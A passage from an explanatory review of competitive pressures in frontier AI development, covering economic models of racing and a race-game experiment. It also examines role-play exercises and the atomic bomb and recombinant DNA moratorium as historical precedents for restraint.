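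Inspection can calm the race while it shows that neither side is close to finishing, but a follower that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The paper therefore recommends combining inspection with a promise to share the value of AGI. In the example, the side that comes second would have to receive about 45 percent of that value for both sides to wait as long as their joint interest requires. That share approaches half as D, the cost of global ruin, grows. The alternative is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of 2D, but the paper concedes that nobody could post that much.

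### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what pushes companies to race. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The baseline comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

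Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. For a racing laboratory the answer is 8.3 percent a month, meaning a reduction of 0.083 in the hazard rate added up over the whole period. This consists of three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25, because a laboratory prefers to have its gains sooner.
- The "hazard externality" accounts for 0.50. A laboratory that speeds up endangers what all three own but counts only its own loss.
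- The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5. Finishing a year earlier multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

If a common rule made all three slow down equally, nobody's odds would change and each would take account of the whole danger. Only the 0.25 for discounting would remain. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the other parts separately or together. (The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for the length of the period to the research share in that row.)

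| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing either the contest or the externality slows the laboratories greatly, because each multiplies the effect of the other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm it does responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize. The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the contest therefore depends on which is removed first. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if the externality is, for an average of 65 percent.

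Gan chose the figure of 7.5 for the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability research. It therefore represents whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained, and is not a direct measurement of competition. It also depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the total pressure needed to explain the same behaviour falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, leaving only about 1 for the contest. Below about 12 percent, the model can explain racing this fast without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though those don't assume a full-speed race. Companies that believed such figures might race mainly because they thought the danger was small.

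One laboratory acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would bring. If every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings, this would work as well as the rule, because nobody could get ahead and all their research would move the same shared frontier. But in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model omits.

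Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. Its audits could still lead laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories would undo some of the benefit by raising capability research to 75 percent, the most the model then allows. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent. A reduction of 21 percentage points would still be a large achievement for an agreement that doesn't limit speed, but the Accord doesn't require any laboratory to increase its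 safety research.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends on the assumption, which Gan acknowledges, that each company chooses one research share for the whole period and so cannot speed up to punish a rival that breaks its pledge. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of that response sustains pacing. A voluntary pledge is therefore more likely to hold than Gan's calculation suggests if companies can detect a breach in time to respond.

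## Experiments and role-play exercises on racing

The threats in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow a race only if competitors respond to each other's moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, examines how people race when they can see what a rival is doing. They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The results supported neither of the main hypotheses they had registered before collecting data. Their better-known findings, about following a rival and the fear of falling behind, come from patterns they looked for afterwards.

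### A race for a £2 prize

Each player acted as a company racing against one other player. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They played at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Each could see the other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

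An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival did. Its drawback was the risk of a setback, in which the player would lose everything earned in the race. That risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 percent group who played Unsafe half the time ran a 30 percent risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

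These rules give a secure leader a selfish reason to be careful. Suppose a player in the 60 percent group is certain to win a nine-round race. One more Unsafe move earns 1.4 units but adds 6.7 percentage points to the risk of losing more than 100. In the 10 percent group, it adds only 1.1 points, so the gain and the expected loss are about equal. But a player who is certain to lose runs no risk and gives up 1.4 units with every Safe move.

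### The predictions that failed

Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 percent or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people to play Safe more often at the higher risk. They had also expected attitudes to risk to matter, and measured them beforehand by having each player choose one of six gambles, but the choice of gamble didn't predict how players raced.

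The experimenters added the 10 percent group after seeing these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (A figure caption in the paper reverses this contrast, but the averages are clear.) The difference from each of the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for age, sex and nationality and account for paired players' influence on each other. The groups also played on different dates, and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. So there is only weak evidence that greater danger made players more careful.

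The incentives may explain why the 60 and 90 percent groups behaved alike. If players could choose only between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, mutual Unsafe play would be the only equilibrium at any maximum risk below about 51 percent. Between 51 and 92 percent, mutual Safe play would also be an equilibrium, as in an assurance game. Both original groups were in that range, where a player's best choice depends on what the rival will do.

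### Following a rival

The later analyses concern how players responded to each other. They are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing the data, so chance patterns are more likely to mislead. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round on. They estimate how each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe move, which are its probability divided by that of a Safe move.

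The clearest pattern is that people tended to copy their rivals' moves. In the regression without interactions between the circumstances, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.863). A player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 70 percent chance after an Unsafe one. In the regressions with interactions, the coefficients are 0.640 and 0.607 for a player who has just played Safe and is level with the rival. If there were no real effect, a result at least as strong as the smaller of these would occur in about two of every thousand experiments (p = 0.002).

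The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a much smaller coefficient, 0.282, and weaker evidence (p = 0.057). This regression allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The experimenters matched players at random, so two people in a pair who both played Unsafe a lot probably influenced each other, but perhaps over the whole race rather than from one move to the next.

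People who played Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to play it later. The coefficient was 0.291 before the researchers accounted for recent moves and 0.217 afterwards, when it was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. Individual choices were still hard to predict. The best regression scored 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent.

A leader that cuts corners to stay ahead may therefore make its follower cut corners as well. The same pattern could help a leader that wants to slow down, because players were more likely to play Safe after a rival had done so. But these players saw every move as soon as the round ended, whereas an AI company can keep a new model secret for months.

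### Whether leaders were more careful

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that players became more cautious when ahead and took more risks when behind, but their regressions support this only in some circumstances. The table shows how each extra step of lead changes the odds of an Unsafe move in the regression that includes interactions and first-round choices. The percentages come from adding the relevant coefficients and converting the totals to odds.

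| What happened in the previous round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| The player played Safe and the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| The player played Unsafe and the rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

The first row comes from a coefficient of −0.296, which is barely significant (p = 0.048). Without the adjustment for first-round choices, it is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). The paper doesn't give a separate test for the other rows. In the simpler regression, which averages over all four situations, the coefficient for being ahead is +0.106, so leaders were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe, but this isn't significant at the 5 percent level either.

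The finding about followers comes from the same numbers, because the regression treats being behind as a negative lead. Each step behind raises the odds of an Unsafe move by about 34 percent after both players have played Safe, but lowers them by about 19 percent after both have played Unsafe. Followers who took more risk may have feared losing, but a player who had given up on winning could also choose Unsafe, since it paid more and losers couldn't suffer a setback. The experimenters asked the players afterwards to explain their choices, and the answers might distinguish these motives, but the paper doesn't report them.

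Leaders' choices may also overstate how much being ahead encourages risk-taking. A player could get ahead only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so people inclined to play Unsafe were more likely to lead. If they kept playing the same way, they could hide a tendency for other players to become more cautious once ahead. Adjusting for the first move removes only part of this problem.

For the same reason, the experiment can't test the selection argument that careless developers are more likely to end up in the lead. Winners had played Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guaranteed this. A test would need a race in which skill or luck could also put a careful player in the lead.

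The results are therefore mildly encouraging about a leader who has been careful and whose rival is being careful too. They provide no evidence that a lead by itself makes people careful, and they suggest that a leader who habitually takes risks will continue to do so.

### One fast move, then caution

To interpret these results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Some players always play Safe and some always play Unsafe. The rest start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival's previous move.

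In this simulated game, everyone playing Safe unconditionally is never an equilibrium, because a player that plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player runs only a 10 percent risk of a setback, since only one of its nine moves is Unsafe. This resembles the hopeful story of a leader that gets ahead and then slows down, but against a rival that copies its moves, the leader loses its advantage in the second round.

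If simulated players strongly favour successful strategies, Unsafe play is very common at a maximum risk of 60 percent and almost disappears at 90 percent. The real players chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. The simulation matches their choices best when the preference for successful strategies is 200 times weaker, which makes the simulated choices much more random. The simulation therefore helps explain the game's incentives, but it is poor evidence that people used these particular strategies.

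### What the experiment leaves out

In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. If one developer's accident could ruin everyone, even a follower with no hope of winning would have reason to avoid causing it, so the experiment may exaggerate how reckless followers would be. It may also exaggerate how cautious leaders would be, because a careful player was safe from the rival's mistakes. A real leader might see no point in caution if it expected a careless rival to cause a disaster anyway.

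Players also had little at stake, receiving £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5. They were individuals, aged 28 on average, with two minutes for each decision. A company's managers have advisers and far more to lose, but they also answer to investors who may want speed.

The players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or promise to share the prize. They couldn't pause either, since even a Safe move took them a step forward. The experiment also doesn't show that competition itself made people less careful, because it had no comparison group who made the same choices without an opponent.

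### Role-playing presidents and chief executives

Players in a role-play exercise can negotiate, keep secrets and invent their own moves, but researchers have much less control than in an experiment. Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise about an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a version that typically has four teams, representing governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it hadn't worked.

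Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe developing the game through more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. At first, players chose their own roles and could try anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. One of these early games, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with a newly completed AGI. Confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent, depending on the source.

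A later version had eight set roles: the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. In each turn, the players negotiated and then assigned a limited supply of AI researchers to projects, openly or in secret. They rolled one die per unit of research talent to find out whether a project succeeded.

In almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could into developing more advanced technology, even when they didn't know what it would be good for and even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Some players agreed to cooperate on safety and to restrict destabilising uses of AI. Avin and colleagues found that everyone benefited from these agreements and often needed them to reach a good outcome. But such agreements don't necessarily slow research down.

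Players reached agreements more easily if they favoured cooperation from the start, or if they began cooperating early and built on it. A common threat, such as a major accident or an unsafe technology close to completion, also helped, and sometimes led players to overlook earlier spying and sabotage. Avin and colleagues don't say how many games produced an agreement, or whether any leader slowed down without one. Redistributing the wealth from AI came up as a topic in at least one game, but they don't say whether any player did it.

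### How the designers shape the outcome

The rules of these games may explain much of the frequent racing. The designers made AI talent scarce to create competition. Players could spend their talent on making products or on moving along a technology tree, where progress on one technology unlocks the next. A player who stopped doing research could therefore have spent talent only on products, unless the facilitator accepted some other idea. The designers also made AI progress unusually fast, partly for drama, and they warn players about this after every game.

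The players' instructions matter too. In the freer version, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. Many players also knew little about what the head of an AI laboratory wants or can do. Even an exact count of how often players raced would therefore be a poor estimate of how often real leaders would. Differences between games played under the same rules are more informative. For example, players reached agreements more easily when cooperation began early. But Avin and colleagues had played only a small number of games with the later rules, and the players who cooperated early may have been more cooperative people.

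Some evidence suggests that role-play can help predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people tried to forecast what the parties to various conflicts would do. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' position, but groups that acted out the conflict were much more accurate. Nobody can yet test the accuracy of role-play in this way for a race to transformative AI. Avin and colleagues also cite research showing that role-players interpret the same briefing differently depending on their role. If people in real companies and governments do the same, some of their conviction that it is "better us than them" may come from the side they are on rather than from evidence about the other side.

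Players' willingness to cooperate after a scare may be less useful in reality than in the game, where everyone sits in the same room. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises about managing an AI crisis rather than a race between developers. In these exercises, international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and governments that relied on the developer's own account of its model couldn't judge the danger with confidence. So even if a near-disaster persuaded a leader and its followers to slow down, they might have too little time to agree on how, unless they had prepared an arrangement beforehand.

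## The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA as precedents

The United States spent four years in the position that these exercises imitate. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. It had several chances to slow down or share what it had, some of them before the bomb existed. In 1974, biologists faced a smaller version of the same choice over recombinant DNA and stopped, but only for a few months.

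### A race against Germany

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom's core, in December 1938 and published the result almost at once. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how two exiled physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, then started the British bomb project with a memorandum. They argued that no shelter could protect a population from such a weapon, so the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of another. They thought Britain should build one quickly, even if it never meant to attack with it. Frisch later said the idea was fairly obvious and some German scientists had very probably had it too.

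The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German physicists understood by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, and in April 1942, three months before the Americans, they reached an important step towards a working reactor. Germany could also have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. But many of its best physicists had fled the Nazis, and in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale effort, just as the Americans were starting theirs. According to Ord, the Americans spent about $1.8 billion in the last three years of the work and $15 million in the three years before. So they spent nearly all the money after Germany had stopped competing seriously.

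Ord still thinks racing was a sensible way to keep Hitler from being the only one with a bomb, given what people knew at the time. But signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter alerting President Roosevelt to the danger, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. Neither side could inspect the other in wartime, so the United States acted as though it might be behind when it was years ahead.

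### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory in January 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he says that fear of a German bomb was his only reason for working on one. The size of the American effort weakened that fear, because he couldn't see how Germany could match it while fighting a war. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

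When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left it on moral grounds. Rotblat says that among those who shared his worries, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

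Rotblat's example couldn't influence many of the other scientists. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a file accusing him of spying, and although Rotblat easily showed that it was worthless, the chief made him keep his reasons for leaving secret. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Any scientists who were waiting for someone else to leave for reasons like his never learned that he had done so.

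The project also had no planned point for reviewing whether it was still needed. By 1945, it had acquired other justifications. Japan was still fighting, and many officials expected an invasion to kill far more people than the bomb would. That was a serious argument for using the bomb, but it differed from the original one, since Japan's own bomb programme hadn't got far. Another justification was the $2 billion already spent. The physicist Leo Szilard reported that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason, because the money was gone whether or not anyone dropped the bomb.

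### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to change the plan. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) expected the American monopoly to last only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science and the Soviet Union was so large that it must have uranium. American industry could build more bombs than a rival's, but these wouldn't protect American cities from a surprise attack. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

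The Franck Report advised against an early surprise attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. If it was possible, the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. Few would trust its proposal to abolish the weapon if it had built the bomb in secret and used it without warning. If there was no hope of agreement, the United States should not even demonstrate the bomb, because an arms race would start the next morning. Five or six more years of quiet work would give it a large stockpile before its rivals were sure that a bomb was possible.

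The second half of this argument is unusual because it gives a leader a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. It does depend on secrecy, however, and Franck and colleagues admitted that leaks might start the race anyway. Soviet spies had already passed on much of the American work.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, who included the Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the report unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). Oppenheimer and three other scientists looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to give Japan a proper chance to surrender first. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman. Groves later dismissed many of the signers. The United States bombed Hiroshima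 on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed to Roosevelt that talks with the Soviet Union begin before the bomb was ready. Ord writes that Bohr convinced the president but that Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, then blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think that Bohr only made Roosevelt suspect he was a security risk. In hindsight, telling the Soviets would have done little harm, since their spies already knew, but Roosevelt could not have taken that into account.

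After the war, the American government considered giving up its monopoly. Byrnes had expected the bomb to give him leverage over the Soviets, and he turned to cooperation when it didn't. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the most detailed American plan in March of that year in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They thought that inspectors alone couldn't stop states from diverting material to bombs, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. If anyone else opened such a plant, that would prove cheating, and inspectors wouldn't need to judge what it was for.

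The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge, factories and bombs in stages. Until the last stage, it would still have facilities on its own soil, which would leave it "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down. One technical weakness was the plan's reliance on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it usable in power stations but hard to use in bombs. This never worked as hoped.

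Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered that once an effective system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share the know-how. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan. The table follows Zaidi and Dafoe's account of all three plans.

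| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The authority does it | Private industry does it under inspection or licence | No special controls |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in stages | The US gives them up after controls are working | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Punishment | Other states respond to a clear warning | Penalties that no state can veto | Each state's own laws, with the veto kept |

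The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an online post, says that haggling continued until the Soviet test of 1949 and that the commission was dissolved in 1952.

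Neither country slowed down during the talks. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, reports that in 1944 two senior science officials expected the lead to last no more than three or four years, much as Franck and colleagues did. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet test came just over four years after the American one and surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

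### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem, because whichever side moved first would have been worse off if the deal had then collapsed. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway after giving up very little. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

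The dispute over vetoes mattered less than it seemed. Critics of Baruch, including the commerce secretary Henry Wallace, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, whatever the voting rules said. Baruch's public insistence on ruling out a veto made it harder for him to compromise.

Joseph Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted a better plan either. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, notes that in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a way for the United States to keep its monopoly. Late in 1946, the Soviet Union did accept the principle of permanent international inspection, partly because a scientific adviser had warned that its position looked weak. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain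 that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin had understood that Truman wouldn't either.

That remark fits both games described at the start. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or only because he was sure they would keep theirs, as in an assurance game. The Americans never disarmed, so nobody found out which was true.

### Whether the offer was sincere

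Historians disagree about what Baruch wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Others think he may have wanted to limit the damage if the Soviets cheated, keep private companies in the nuclear industry, or avoid being a mere "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* describes the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at international control.

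Some of the disagreement disappears when we look at particular people at particular times. Zaidi and Dafoe find that all the evidence suggests the writers of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed their plan could work. They also conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost any hope it once had, and that both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda. The plan could therefore have been sincere when it was written, even if the administration no longer believed in it a few months later.

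The terms alone can't show whether the United States meant to disarm. A leader would want to keep its bombs until the controls worked if it meant to disarm but distrusted its rival, or if it meant to keep them forever and expected a refusal. To tell which was true, the Soviets would have needed the United States to make a real sacrifice early on, such as halting production for a fixed period. It never did, and it made bombs throughout the talks, which gave the Soviets reason to doubt it. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough.

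### Reactors in return for restraint

By 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain both had atomic bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. That December, President Eisenhower offered to share the civilian benefits. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to many countries, which promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan, since it didn't own the world's uranium or run its dangerous nuclear plants. The Los Alamos National Laboratory nevertheless traces part of the modern system of nuclear safeguards back to that plan.

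The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this exchange into a general rule and required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty therefore restrained mainly the followers, while the leaders shared nuclear technology for electricity and medicine but kept their military power.

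North Korea's history shows how sharing nuclear technology can help bring inspectors into a country. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors. When IAEA inspectors took samples in 1992, they found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. Without the treaty, they would have had no right to look. But the discovery didn't end the programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq was also a member, but inspectors there mostly visited declared sites and missed a large secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

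India's case shows how sharing nuclear technology can spread the ability to build weapons. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on condition that India use them peacefully. India used plutonium from this reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no general duty to open its nuclear plants to inspectors.

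We can't tell from these cases how many bombs there would have been without the bargain. A state that already wants a bomb has more reason than others to ask for a reactor, so some of the apparent effect of sharing may be due to which states asked for help. The statistical studies that Stafford and Trager cite, discussed earlier, also have conflicting results. In their model of sharing to deter a race, the leader can stop handing over discoveries as soon as the follower cheats. A country that supplies a reactor can cut off the fuel, but it can't take back what the recipient's engineers have learned.

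### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus can cause tumours in rodents, colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment.

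In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists, several of them leaders in the new field, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter advised only caution in putting other animal DNA into bacteria, so most research with the technique could continue.

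The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people, mostly molecular biologists from the United States and abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work would need only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work would need sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. They also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

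In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed rules along these lines. Laboratories that broke them could lose their funding, though private companies complied only by choice. The NIH relaxed the rules from the end of the 1970s, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The scientists had paused their work without knowing how large the risk was, and resumed it under rules that the NIH could later loosen.

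### Why competitors complied

As far as anyone knows, academic scientists observed the moratorium. They sacrificed little, since it covered a narrow range of experiments and would probably end with the planned conference. The scientists who called for it were also giving up experiments of their own, so their rivals had less reason to suspect a trick. A laboratory that cheated would have had trouble benefiting, because scientists win credit by publishing and a paper would have revealed the breach. Many competitors also depended on the same few funders, one of which, Britain's Medical Research Council, told its scientists to stop.

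Compliance became less straightforward as the potential rewards grew. In 1977, a San Francisco team trying to copy the rat gene for insulin used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The next year, a Harvard team racing to make human insulin took its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England because American rules made work with human genes difficult. The company Genentech won that race with genes it had built chemically, which the strictest rules didn't cover. The rules still limited what the competitors did, but each now had a reason to look for the quickest way to satisfy or avoid them.

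During the 1970s, the Soviet Union built up a secret biological weapons programme that aimed, among other things, to use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The 1974 letter had asked everyone to defer that kind of experiment. It isn't clear that the programme did any such experiments during the seven months of the pause, but a voluntary appeal would have done little to restrain it. The programme used the same technology as the university laboratories, but it worked in secret and had a use for dangerous results. Other governments learned its full extent only after scientists began defecting in 1989.

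### Comparing the cases

| | Bomb project, 1942–45 | American monopoly, 1945–49 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Mainly Germany | The Soviet Union | Many laboratories, often with shared funders |
| Could rivals see the work? | Hardly at all | Only through spies and public statements | Mostly, through publications |
| Prize | Not losing the war to a German bomb | Military power | Discoveries and prestige, with little money yet |
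| Agreement about the danger | Wide agreement that a bomb would be terrible | The same | Agreement that the risk was unknown and worth checking |
| Restraint | None | An offer, but no pause | A short pause, then rules |

The pause on recombinant DNA research succeeded even though it involved more competitors than the race for the atomic bomb. Polborn's earlier model would predict this, because restraint in it is hardest with two players, but other differences between the cases could easily explain the result. Whether rivals could see each other's work seems more important than how many there were. American scientists kept working on the bomb partly because they couldn't see that Germany had stopped, whereas biologists could expect to read about a rival's breach of the pause in a journal.

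Agreement about the danger wasn't enough to produce restraint. American and Soviet leaders both knew what atomic bombs could do to a city, and each wanted them for that reason. The biologists feared an accident that would help nobody, so a scientist who prevented one gave up only time. It is much harder to give up a technology when its danger is the reason for wanting it. The bomb's builders did worry about a similar accident, that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they could deal with it by calculation without slowing the project much.

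Artificial intelligence shares features with both technologies. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI is less like the bomb in that private companies are doing most of the development and much of the knowledge is public. They also expect AI's accident risks to be harder to recognise and manage than those of nuclear weapons, and its development to be harder to verify. A state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful.

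The bomb and recombinant DNA differed in nearly all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Two cases are also weak evidence of how often leaders hold back. If leaders held back 20 percent of the time, two cases picked at random would include exactly one with restraint 32 percent of the time. The chance would be the same if leaders held back 80 percent of the time, and it would be 50 percent if they held back half the time. These two cases also weren't picked at random. Writers return to the bomb because it was dramatic and left excellent records, and to Asilomar because the scientists did stop.

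Zaidi and Dafoe treat the bomb's history as a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the result, and they suggest learning from the decisions made along the way rather than from the outcome. A single case can still disprove the claim that competitors never hold back. The biologists of 1974 were competing hard for discoveries, yet they stopped some recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been hurt and before any law required it.

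## What AI developers have promised about slowing down

The biologists of 1974 asked for a pause in work they were ready to do, whereas AI developers have mostly made promises about dangers their models did not yet pose. The easiest way to judge such a promise is to ask what triggers it, who decides whether that has happened, what the company must then do, and what releases the company from it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

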